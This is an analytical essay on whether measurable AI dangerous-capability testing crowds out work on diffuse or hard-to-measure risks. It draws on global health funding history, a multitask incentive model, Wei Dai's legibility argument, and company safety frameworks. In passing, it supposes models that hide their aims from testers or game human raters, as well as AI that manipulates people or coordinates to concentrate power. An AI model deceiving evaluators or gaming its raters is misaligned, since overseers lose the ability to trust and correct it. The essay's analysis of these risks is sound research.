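# Do measurable dangerous-capability risks crowd out harder-to-measure AI safety work? The evidence from AI and from global health funding

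## What is the worry, and what do "vertical" and "horizontal" funding mean?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of the safety work that companies and governments do is testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that would enable severe harm, such as giving real help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. Critics worry that this testing draws money, people and attention away from risks that nobody knows how to test for. People in global health have had a similar argument since the 1970s. Donors had to choose between campaigns against single diseases and the clinics, staff and laboratories that every patient needs, and researchers later collected a good deal of data on how the campaigns affected the rest of health care. Nobody seems to have compared the two fields at length, so any lesson for AI from the health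 data is an inference, and the parallel may fail in places.

The risk that AI will help novices make a virus is one that people can test. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a working lab to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the ordinary internet, while the other half also had the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI help finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers' pooled estimate was that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible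 range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is imprecise and concerns models that developers have since replaced, but anyone with a lab can run the same experiment on a newer model.

No comparable experiment has tested whether citizens lose influence over their government as officials hand more decisions to AI. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, write that there are "no widely accepted metrics" for this kind of erosion, and that existing AI evaluations do not assess it. They propose some metrics of their own, so they evidently think it can be measured, but there is no measure that people agree on and use. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview on the website of RAND, the policy institute where both work, Boudreaux adds that there may be no clear moment at which people lose their agency. Some data exist on private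 life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, found that some users let the assistant script a personal decision and then appeared to follow the script word for word. But researchers can learn little from chat logs about voters' influence over government.

### Hard to measure is not the same as diffuse

AI companies have published policies, called frontier safety frameworks, for risks they can test for. A framework states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. This design suits any risk that can be tested for.

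It also suits risks that are legible, meaning that decision-makers can readily understand them, often because a test or a number represents them. The term comes from a post on the forum LessWrong. *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* argues that company leaders and policymakers will hold back a model over problems they understand but release it despite problems they don't. It adds that illegible problems are probably illegible to researchers and funders too, who therefore neglect them. Legible and measurable risks overlap a lot but are not identical, since people understand the danger of nuclear war without having a test for it.

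Two more terms describe what tends to fall outside the frameworks. A diffuse risk is one whose harm builds up from many small effects, with no single event or model to blame. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, describes the feared result as a drift in which institutions "slowly cease to serve human interests". A structural risk arises from how AI changes incentives, markets and institutions, rather than from a single misuse or malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued for this category in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) because analysts had sorted AI risks into deliberate misuse and accidental failure, and AI's possible effect on nuclear deterrence fits neither. Many structural risks are also diffuse, but if AI made nuclear deterrence unstable, the harm could come within hours.

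People who complain about neglected AI risks often treat "hard to measure" and "diffuse" as the same thing, but a risk can be one without the other. If a model has learned to hide its aims from its testers, the risk is very hard to measure, because a model with nothing to hide would behave just as well under test. But that risk isn't diffuse, since it comes from one model and one developer is to blame. Job loss is diffuse, because it would come from thousands of separate decisions by employers, yet statistical offices publish employment figures every month, although they can't easily tell which losses AI caused. The loss of citizens' influence is both diffuse and hard to measure, which may be why it is so often used as the example.

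The distinction makes the worry partly testable. If neglect comes from a lack of measurement, research on models that hide their aims should be short of money and people. If it comes from diffuseness, work on job loss should be short of both, despite all the statistics. The remedies also differ, because better tests would help with hidden aims, while a better unemployment figure won't help until some institution is responsible for acting on it.

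### Vertical, horizontal and diagonal

In global health, a vertical programme is funding for one disease or intervention, usually with its own staff, supplies and targets. Horizontal funding pays for shared services such as clinics, staff, laboratories and records. Mozambique took a vertical approach when it began to offer HIV drugs on a large scale in 2004, providing them through new "day hospitals" beside the existing hospitals. *Integration of HIV/AIDS services into African primary health care* (Pfeiffer, Montoya and colleagues, 2010) reports that the day hospitals had their own pharmacies, data systems, health workers and even waiting areas.

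The classic statement of the horizontal ideal is the *Declaration of Alma-Ata* (1978), which delegates from 134 governments adopted at the International Conference on Primary Health Care in Soviet Kazakhstan. It set the goal that by the year 2000 all people should be healthy enough to lead "a socially and economically productive life". The delegates planned to achieve this through primary health care, which they defined broadly to include safe water, sanitation, food supply, vaccination, care for mothers and children, essential drugs and health education, with help from agriculture, housing and public works. The historian Cueto (2004) notes that it was not clear how anyone would pay for this.

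Within a year, Walsh and Warren replied in *Selective Primary Health Care* that the Alma-Ata goal was "above reproach" but unattainable, given its cost and the number of trained people it needed. They proposed ranking diseases by how common they were, how much death and disability they caused, and how feasible they were to control. Malaria ranked high because it killed about a million African children a year and there were cheap ways to fight it. Lassa fever was far deadlier to those who caught it, but it ranked low because nobody knew how it spread. For poor areas, they suggested a short package of a few vaccines, malaria drugs for feverish children, rehydration salts for diarrhoea and encouragement to breastfeed.

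Walsh and Warren based their case on the cost of preventing one death of an infant or young child. They put it at $200 to $250 for the selective package, against a median of $700 for general primary care (for infants alone) and $3,600 to $4,300 for community water and sanitation. The comparison is somewhat suspect because the package's figure was a projection for a model district in Africa, since nobody had yet run such a programme. The figures for general care came from real projects, the cheapest of which prevented an infant death for $144, less than the projection. Walsh and Warren also counted only deaths. They acknowledge leaving out other benefits, such as the time women save when they no longer have to carry water, "because they are much more difficult to quantify". Measured by deaths alone, water and sanitation looks more than fourteen times as expensive as the package. It might have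 ranked lower anyway, but the choice of measure helped set the priority, which is what critics of AI testing fear.

Selective care won over the donors. A 1979 meeting in Bellagio, Italy, sponsored by the Rockefeller Foundation, took up the idea, and the UN children's agency UNICEF later promoted a version called GOBI: growth monitoring, oral rehydration, breastfeeding and immunisation. According to Cueto, money for these four seemed easier to raise because they had clear targets and could produce signs of success quickly. He also records achievements, such as in Colombia, where the share of infants with the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from 9% in 1975 to 87% in 1990. Supporters of the Alma-Ata approach accused advocates of selective care of diverting attention from basic health services and from the social causes of disease. Kenneth Newell, one of the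 architects of primary health care, called the selective approach a "counter-revolution".

GOBI left out acute respiratory infections, a major killer of infants, and this complicates the analogy with AI. The omission had little to do with measurement, since people could count those deaths as well as any others. Walsh and Warren had ranked the infections lower because many different germs cause them and the remedies looked few, expensive and doubtful. Cueto adds that treatment needed antibiotics, which health workers without medical training weren't allowed to use in many countries. So donors were choosing problems they could solve cheaply as well as problems they could measure, and we can't always tell from the health record which reason mattered. Similarly, an AI company might work on bioweapons tests because the risk is measurable, or because it knows what to do when a model fails one.

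The sums became far larger after 2000. Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries, started that year. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria followed in 2002, and in 2003 President George W. Bush pledged $15 billion to PEPFAR, the US President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, which became the largest national programme against a single disease. Shiffman reports in *HIV/AIDS and the rest of the global health agenda* that yearly funding against HIV in low- and middle-income countries rose 28-fold between 1996 and 2005, to $8.3 billion. There was also a backlash. In *The history of AIDS exceptionalism*, Smith and Whiteside (2010) quote the critic Roger England, who complained that HIV caused 3.7% of deaths but received 25% of international health aid, and that the AIDS effort pulled staff out of public health services.

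Some people thought the dispute between vertical and horizontal funding was a mistake. The diagonal approach uses disease-specific money and targets to build shared health services as well. In *The 'diagonal' approach to Global Fund financing*, Ooms, Van Damme and colleagues (2008) credit the term to Julio Frenk and Jaime Sepúlveda. They argue that AIDS treatment can't expand for long without more health workers and functioning supply systems, so AIDS money has to pay for those too. Mozambique tried something like this from 2005, moving HIV treatment into ordinary clinics. By the end of 2008, HIV money had helped renovate 22 laboratories and 11 pharmacies, according to Pfeiffer and colleagues, several of whom worked for the organisation that supported the change.

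### Three claims, and what would count as evidence

Critics of vertical funding made at least three separate claims, and it is easy to apply all of them to AI without noticing.

One worry is that measurable work takes resources from other work. Crowding out, or displacement, happens when more effort on one thing causes less effort on another than there would otherwise have been. A small example is a nurse who leaves a children's ward for a better-paid job in an HIV clinic.

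A different claim is that targets distort the measured work itself. Health staff who must report a number may pursue it at the expense of patients, and an AI developer could likewise get better at passing a capability test than at preventing the harm the test is meant to warn of. This can happen even if no money or staff move from one area of work to another.

Another claim is that the shared system is neglected, with every programme meeting its own targets while the clinics and records they all depend on decay. The nearest equivalents in AI safety are probably things like outside researchers' access to models, the reporting of incidents, and officials who understand the technology. Both this claim and crowding out concern spillovers, which are a programme's good or bad effects on something outside its aim. For example, HIV funding has a good spillover when it pays to renovate a laboratory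 that every patient then uses.

People often misjudge crowding out because they try to infer it from a budget. Suppose funders spend $100 million a year on AI safety, with $40 million for capability testing and $60 million for everything else. Some years later they spend $200 million, of which testing gets $140 million. The other work's share of the safety portfolio (the division of money, people and attention among AI risks) has fallen from 60% to 30%, but the amount it gets is still $60 million. Whether testing has crowded it out depends on what it would have received without the boom in testing, which the budget doesn't show. If its funding would have grown to $90 million, the boom cost it $30 million. If funders would otherwise have lost interest and cut it to $30 million, the boom doubled its funding.

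In comparing 3.7% with 25%, England objects to HIV's share of funding, but the comparison alone does not show that HIV displaced other health funding. In *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011) distinguish HIV's plainly large share of health aid from the question of whether it diverted money from other health needs. Displacement can also go unnoticed when total health spending stays flat. Ooms and colleagues recount that in October 2002, Uganda's finance ministry ruled that a Global Fund grant would not raise the country's health spending, because the government would reduce its own spending by the same amount. The Fund's director objected. Whether patients with other diseases lost out would have depended on which budget lines the ministry cut.

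Researchers can't observe what would have happened without a grant, so they have to estimate it. A common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that got a programme with the change in places that did not. Health researchers can do this because PEPFAR concentrated on some countries and left others out. AI safety has no comparable group of unaffected countries, so any claim that testing has crowded out other work there relies on a guess about what funders and researchers would have done otherwise.

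## Why might work on measurable problems draw effort away from others, or support it?

Guessing what AI safety researchers would have done without the boom in capability testing requires a theory of how people respond to rewards. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) provide one in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Around 1990, Americans were debating whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drill pupils in the basic skills that the tests covered, at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out the conditions under which the opponents would be right.

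In older economic models, an employee had one task and did more of it when the reward for results was stronger. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employee has several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. A reward for a measured task then also changes how the employee divides time and attention among them. For example, factory workers paid per item may make more items of worse quality, or neglect the machines they share.

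### Two tasks and one number

In a simple version of the model, a researcher puts effort e1 into testing AI models for dangerous capabilities and effort e2 into studying a diffuse risk. Each unit of effort on testing brings a reward b1, made up of the pay, grants and prestige that depend on results. Each unit of effort on the diffuse risk brings b2. Nobody can pay for results there, so b2 stands for whatever else draws people to the work, such as conviction or a grant given on trust. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that people do some unmeasured work without any incentive pay, and that this matters a good deal when a job has several tasks.

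Effort also has a cost to the researcher:

cost = (e1² + e2²)/2 + k·e1·e2

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort on a task is harder to supply than the one before. The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how work on one task changes how hard the other is. If k is positive, time spent on testing makes it harder to fit in work on the diffuse risk, while a negative k means that testing makes that work easier.

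The researcher adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. That gives two equations, b1 = e1 + k·e2 and b2 = e2 + k·e1, and solving them gives:

e2 = (b2 − k·b1)/(1 − k²)

The formula for e1 is the same with the two rewards swapped. In this example, b2 stays at 1 while funders raise b1 from 1 to 1.5.

| k | Effort on testing | Effort on the diffuse risk |
|---|---|---|
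| 0.5 | rises from 0.67 to 1.33 | falls from 0.67 to 0.33 |
| 0 | rises from 1.00 to 1.50 | stays at 1.00 |
| −0.5 | rises from 2.00 to 2.67 | rises from 2.00 to 2.33 |

When k is 0.5, increasing the reward for testing halves the effort spent on the diffuse risk, although nobody has cut its funding and the researcher cares about it as much as before. Total effort grows from 1.33 to 1.67, so someone who looked only at the total would miss the decline. When k is −0.5, the same increase in the reward raises effort on the diffuse risk by a sixth.

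The important question is therefore whether k is positive or negative. It is positive when the tasks compete for the same scarce people. An engineer who can measure the full extent of a model's knowledge of viruses could probably also investigate whether models have hidden aims, but not at the same time. It is negative when the tasks share infrastructure. Secure computers, software that runs thousands of test conversations and an agreement that lets outsiders examine unreleased models could all serve both kinds of work once somebody has paid for them. Health programmes had both effects, hiring staff away from other services in some places and renovating shared clinics in others.

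The answer may also depend on scale. A single researcher has a fixed number of hours, so k is probably positive. An institute can spread the cost of its computers over several teams. Over a decade, a boom in testing might train people who later move to other problems. Evidence that testing pulled staff off another project at one company would therefore be of little use in judging the whole field.

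In Holmstrom and Milgrom's equations, the best reward depends on how the tasks interact in the employee's costs, not on how they interact in their benefits to the employer. So k need not be negative just because society needs both kinds of work and each makes the other more valuable. Good tests for bioweapons and good democratic oversight of AI might well be useless without each other, but a researcher with a deadline for the tests still has no more time for the oversight.

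### How strongly should a funder reward the measurable work?

Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best reward, b1, for the measured task. If measurement is perfect and the researcher does some of both tasks, it equals the value to the funder of a unit of measured work, minus k times the value of a unit of unmeasured work. Suppose a unit of testing is worth 2 and a unit of work on the diffuse risk is worth 1. With k at 0.5, the funder should reward testing at 1.5, which is less than it is worth. With k at −0.5, the best reward is 2.5, because testing also increases the other work. Noisy measurement moves the best reward closer to zero, since people who dislike risk want compensation when their pay depends partly on luck.

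In an extreme case, the best reward for measurable work is zero. Contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and miserable for the homeowner. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain this by assuming that a builder can move hours freely between speed, which the homeowner can measure, and attention to detail, which they can't. Any bonus for speed, however small, would then lead the builder to spend every hour on speed and none on detail. A builder on a fixed fee has no reason to favour either and will do some of both if asked. The assumption is strong, and most jobs probably fall between this case and the k of 0.5 above.

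Indirect evidence from business fits the model. Owners of franchised fast-food restaurants paid the parent company at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically had no incentive pay at all. The model accounts for this difference because a manager with a large bonus for sales would neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure and belongs to someone else. These figures show how companies set pay, but not whether employees shift their effort when pay changes, which is the relevant question for AI safety.

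The employer in the model can remedy this by giving one worker all the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and another worker the rest, with weak rewards. An AI company could likewise set targets for a testing team but not for a team working on risks that are hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that employers can't always separate tasks this way, as with speed and quality on a production line. AI safety has a further difficulty, because researchers mostly choose their own jobs, while the employer in the model assigns them. If the testing job offers better pay and more prestige, the two kinds of work will compete for recruits instead of for each researcher's time.

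### When an alarm enlarges the budget

A visible problem can also bring new money and people into the field. A minister who first takes AI seriously because of bioweapons might later fund research on other AI risks.

In the worked example, where k is 0.5, raising b1 by 0.5 does not reduce work on the diffuse risk if b2 also rises by 0.25. More generally, b2 has to rise by k times the increase in b1. Adding researchers can also make up for the loss. Each researcher now does half as much work on the diffuse risk as before, so the total stays the same if the alarm doubles the number of researchers and rises by half if the number triples.

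Two people can therefore disagree in good faith about how work on measurable risks has affected work on diffuse ones. A researcher whose colleagues left work on diffuse risks to build tests is right that testing drew them away. A funder who sees more work on diffuse risks than five years ago may also be right that alarm over bioweapons brought in the money for it.

### Could solving visible problems do harm?

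In the two-task model, the worst that measurable work can do is take effort from something else. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, made a stronger claim in November 2025, in the post that introduced the term "legible" to this debate. *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* is short, and its argument has four steps:

1. Company leaders and policymakers hold back an AI only for open problems that they understand.
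2. The date of deployment therefore depends on when researchers solve the visible problems.
3. Faster work on visible problems brings that date forward.
4. Researchers then have less time to solve the obscure problems before the AI is in use.

Dai concludes that, for someone worried about human extinction, work on highly visible problems has low or even negative value. He compares it to research that makes AI more powerful, because both bring forward the date when powerful AI is deployed.

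This can happen even if nobody changes jobs. Suppose researchers are on course to solve a visible problem in year 5 and an obscure one in year 8. Leaders who are unaware of the obscure problem deploy in year 5, exposing the world to it for three years. If a funder instead hires extra people for the visible problem, taking nobody from the obscure one, and they solve it in year 3, leaders deploy then and the exposure lasts five years. But if somebody explains the obscure problem to the leaders in year 4 of the original schedule, they wait until year 8 and there is no exposure. That is why Dai thinks that making an obscure problem visible is "almost as good as solving it".

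When a reader asked for examples of visible problems that would lead most AI companies to hold back a model, Dai included help with terrorism, such as building bioweapons. In their frontier safety frameworks, companies come close to promising to hold models back for such problems, as the first step of his argument assumes. If they keep that promise, his argument applies most strongly to the risks that capability tests cover.

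Dai's argument applies more to fixes than to tests. If a test shows that a model is skilled with viruses, leaders have a reason to wait until a safeguard satisfies them. One reader similarly argued that if defences against attacks on AI systems keep failing, publishing those results could support more cautious policy. People who object to "capability testing" on Dai's grounds should therefore say whether they mean the tests or the safeguards that follow.

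Economists call the general pattern risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, in which people respond to a safety measure by taking more risk. A review by Hedlund (2000), which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises, found the effect in some settings but not others, depending on how visible the measure was, how much people thought it helped, whether they had a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they had. An AI company that has just fixed a well-known problem would seem to meet all four conditions. But most research on the effect concerns personal injury and health, and a company's decision to release a product may not work the same way.

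Modeling Cooperation, a group that built a web app for exploring a model of AI competition, asks readers to imagine a related scenario in which a breakthrough makes AI safer with little loss of performance, yet several years later companies deploy systems that are just as risky as before. This outcome is milder than Dai's, because the breakthrough only fails to reduce risk.

### Do leaders wait?

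The most common objection in replies to *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* was to the first step of its argument, which one reader called "the halt assumption". In 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly called itself "MechaHitler". Despite this highly visible problem, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week later. Another reader expected competition to push leaders into deploying a system even if someone showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third blamed the habits of the software industry, which has rushed releases since it became able to fix products over the internet.

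These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. As another reader pointed out, the models that companies have released so far aren't that dangerous, so we can't infer from careless releases what leaders would do with a dangerous one. Dai gave a different answer. He replaced "visible problems" with "problems that would really hold up deployment" and kept the rest of the argument. This change preserves the logic but narrows the argument's scope, because if hardly any problems hold up deployment, very little safety work does the harm he describes.

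Whether a faster fix to the visible problem does more good than harm depends partly on how likely leaders are to wait for it before deploying. Let p be the chance that they would wait. If they would have waited, the faster fix prevents no harm from the visible problem, and the earlier deployment adds some harm H from the obscure problem. If they would have deployed anyway, the fix prevents harm V. The fix therefore does more good than harm when (1 − p)·V is greater than p·H. If V and H are equal, this requires leaders to be more likely to deploy than to wait. If p is 0.9, V has to be more than nine times as large as H. The calculation leaves out any benefit of having the AI sooner, but it implies that, contrary to what one might expect, people who trust AI companies to act responsibly have more reason to accept Dai's argument than people who don't.

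Research on technology races gives some idea of what p depends on. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. The firms race forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two rival states and found that if they are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a two-player race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. Together, these results suggest that leaders are most likely to wait when they believe the danger is severe and no rival is ahead of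 them. However, two of the three are mathematical models, and the players in the experiment were not running companies.

Some visible problems would not delay a model's release even if they went unsolved. Dai traced his argument to the bad feeling he had on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. A reader replied that this was a poor example, because Carlsmith would be working on the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, and the company would be extremely unlikely to delay a model because that document was mediocre. On this view, his work improves the document without changing the release date.

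### Stepping stones

Dai anticipated another objection and credited it to Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. As Dai reports Christiano's view, solving an obscure problem can require solving a visible one first. Here the obscure problem is how to keep an AI acting as people intend when its work is too advanced for them to check. Researchers may first need to get today's models to behave, because doing so gives them the knowledge and skill for the harder problem.

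This is the case of a negative k. In the example with dates, the extra hiring brought deployment forward by two years. If the same work also helped researchers solve the obscure problem three years sooner, in year 5, the exposure would last two years instead of the original three. If it brought the solution forward by only one year, the exposure would last four. So visible work reduces the exposure only if it speeds up the solution of obscure problems by more than it speeds up deployment.

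Dai replied that there may be even more obscure problems than Christiano's, which work on RLHF would not prepare people for, and that these would be safer and more valuable to work on. That may be true of some of them. For example, training a chatbot to be polite seems unlikely to help anyone protect voters' influence over their government.

The researcher John Wentworth thought Dai had the wrong mechanism. He argued that the methods people use on visible problems often make the obscure ones worse, and he wasn't very worried that progress on visible problems would give leaders false confidence. His main example was RLHF. A common worry about RLHF is that a model trained to please its raters may learn to look good wherever they can't check. If Wentworth is right, k is positive for a reason unrelated to scarce staff. He was also suspicious of any argument that people should avoid doing something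 good because others will respond badly. Dai answered that the case against making AI more powerful has the same form, since a powerful AI does harm only if somebody deploys it or fails to secure it.

In a talk titled *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger described a mechanism that doesn't depend on cautious leaders. Companies have little reason to deploy an AI that ignores what its users want. Once it mostly does what they ask, it is useful enough that companies have a huge incentive to deploy it, even though nobody knows how it works or whether to trust it. Krueger calls this stage the "ditch of danger". His point applies to methods like RLHF, which make a better product, but much less to bioweapons safeguards, since few customers will pay more for a chatbot because it refuses to help make bioweapons.

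Working on problems once they become visible also has practical advantages. Researchers can run experiments on a problem they can demonstrate in a real model, and they can tell when a solution has failed. Dai had compared visible and obscure problems "all else being equal, such as tractability", but one reader objected that all else is rarely equal. The reader argued that safety work is most valuable just before AI becomes dangerous, when the problems will be easiest to see and study. However, visible problems attract more people, so each additional researcher may add less.

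### Who can see an obscure problem?

If leaders respond only to problems they can see, the best work may be to make obscure problems visible. This was Dai's main advice, and he thought it more useful than trying to solve either visible or obscure problems. It carries no risk of hastening deployment, and leaders are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't know they have. It might also win over funders and researchers who had neglected these problems.

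Several readers asked what the obscure problems were. Five days later Dai published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). It includes the possibilities that AI will manipulate people, that the power AI gives people will corrupt their values, and that AI systems will coordinate so well that wealth and power end up in very few hands. The last is a structural risk. Dai admitted feeling somewhat hopeless about making all of the problems clear to the people who matter, even with the greatest plausible effort.

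A problem can also be visible to some people and not to others. One reader noted that the gradual loss of human influence seems obvious to some AI safety researchers, while others think it will be no problem if AI systems do what people want. Another objected that Dai's division is too clean, since a half-visible problem often becomes clearer when people try to solve it. In that case, solving the problem and explaining it are hard to separate, and so are their effects on when AI systems are deployed.

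Arguments against measurable work can also draw effort away from important problems, if most obscure problems are obscure because they don't matter. One reader described a world in which visibility tracks importance fairly well and leaders don't wait for problems to be solved anyway. In that world, Dai's post would draw scarce researchers away from urgent problems and into "fruitless navel-gazing". At least one person reported a small shift in the direction Dai recommended, saying the post had made them care slightly less about protection against chemical, biological and nuclear threats from AI.

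Funders can't easily tell which of these situations they are in. Another reader, who had given up a lot of income to work on obscure problems, asked how anyone could know which people doing such work were achieving something and which were wasting their time. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's measurement problem. A funder who gives money on trust because nobody can measure the results will sometimes fund work that achieves nothing without ever finding out.

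Dai later suggested that leaders could accept that important problems they can't see probably exist, and stop basing decisions only on the ones they can see. Nobody would then need to explain every problem to them separately. But such problems could always exist, so leaders following this principle couldn't tell when it would be safe to go ahead. A company under pressure from competitors is unlikely to wait for a condition that nobody can define.

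How much of this effort is necessary depends on whether obscure problems will become obvious on their own. One reply to *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* traced Dai's logic to a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris imagined a company about to deploy a transformative AI and doing its best on safety, and asked what research he could do now that would improve its plans. On this approach, researchers can work on a problem that companies currently overlook, so that a solution is ready when the companies discover its importance. The commenter thought many safety researchers expect companies to make such discoveries, because more capable AI will make its problems apparent, as when newspapers began to report on chatbots and psychosis. Dai is more pessimistic, at least about philosophical problems. Diffuse risks also challenge the optimists' view, because they may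 never produce an incident that newspapers report.

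## Which risks do company frameworks, laws and government institutes cover?

A risk that gets no news coverage can still get attention if a written rule requires somebody to look for it. AI companies' safety frameworks, several laws and the remits of government institutes all list risks to look for. Most of the lists share a core of weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. They differ mainly over risks such as manipulation, and the European Union's list is unusual in including the concentration of power and risks to democracy.

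### From test to decision

For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Both definitions appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report on the model's abilities and risks that the company published when it released the model.

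The trial with 153 novices is relevant to CB-1 because 81% of the participants were undergraduates. Few people in either group finished the core tasks, but Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got that far. The AI group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. In the cloning task, however, the models often gave participants the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

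It is hard to say whether this counts as "significant" help, because the definition of CB-1 includes no figure and the trial's overall estimate was too imprecise.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added stronger safeguards to new models by November 2025, three months before the trial's results came out, because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). A developer following this approach treats a model as having crossed the threshold when it is unsure, so imprecise evidence counts in favour of safeguards.

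In September 2026, Anthropic evaluated Mythos 5.1 with automated tests and exercises by human experts. In two of the automated tests, the model had to plan how to obtain a dangerous virus. It scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On virology questions that included images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22. On a test of designing DNA that would get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, it met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the DNA would work in a laboratory.

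Anthropic concluded from these results that the model may have crossed CB-1. It said this was "difficult to say with full confidence", but treated the model as if it had. As a result, software checks conversations as they happen, only approved users can get exemptions, and outsiders can earn rewards for finding ways around the safeguards. Anthropic also protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft.

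The evidence on CB-2 was more mixed. Anthropic asked experts to work out catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. In another exercise, two plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly better overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

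That result suggests the model can make up for a good deal of missing expertise, although five teams is a very small sample and the specialists were not necessarily world leaders. Anthropic nevertheless decided that the model had not crossed CB-2, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It still restricted the model's help with some advanced biology, as it had for the previous version.

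Later models were also judged to be below CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks afterwards, reports that the model differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and shares several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce what participants had produced with it, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Yet no participant's plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

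Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what higher number would have changed its conclusion. He calls the assessments "a function of vibes", and doubts that this method would give advance warning of a model that overcomes its predecessors' weaknesses. The criticism seems fair, because although people can measure a great deal about biological risk, somebody at the company still has to weigh the measurements and make a judgement. A judgement about citizens' influence over government would have far less data behind it, but would not be a wholly different kind of decision.

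Anthropic has also changed what its thresholds mean. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database of company policies, the CB-2 threshold used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the newer wording, a model meets the threshold only if it could replace a world-leading specialist. That sounds like a higher bar, though Anthropic called the change a clarification. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of an earlier system card, Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026, when its framework began to put less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk.

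A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. Anthropic's latest model comes in two forms, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Wei Dai argues that solving visible problems brings deployment forward. Here, that argument applies mainly to the safeguards, because they allow Anthropic to offer Fable to everyone.

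### What the companies put on their lists

At least 12 companies had published or announced frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. Bengio and colleagues list Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. None of them is Chinese. The frameworks focus mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously, though some developers consider other risks. In the 2026 edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues add that some prominent risks get less emphasis.

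OpenAI has been unusually open about how it chooses which risks to list. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework set five conditions: the harm had to be plausible, it had to be measurable, it had to be severe, AI had to add to the existing danger, and the harm had to be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These conditions exclude many hard-to-measure risks and, separately, many diffuse ones. A slow harm could qualify if nobody could undo it, but it would also have to be measurable. OpenAI's list therefore depends partly on measurement by design, which partly supports the critics' complaint.

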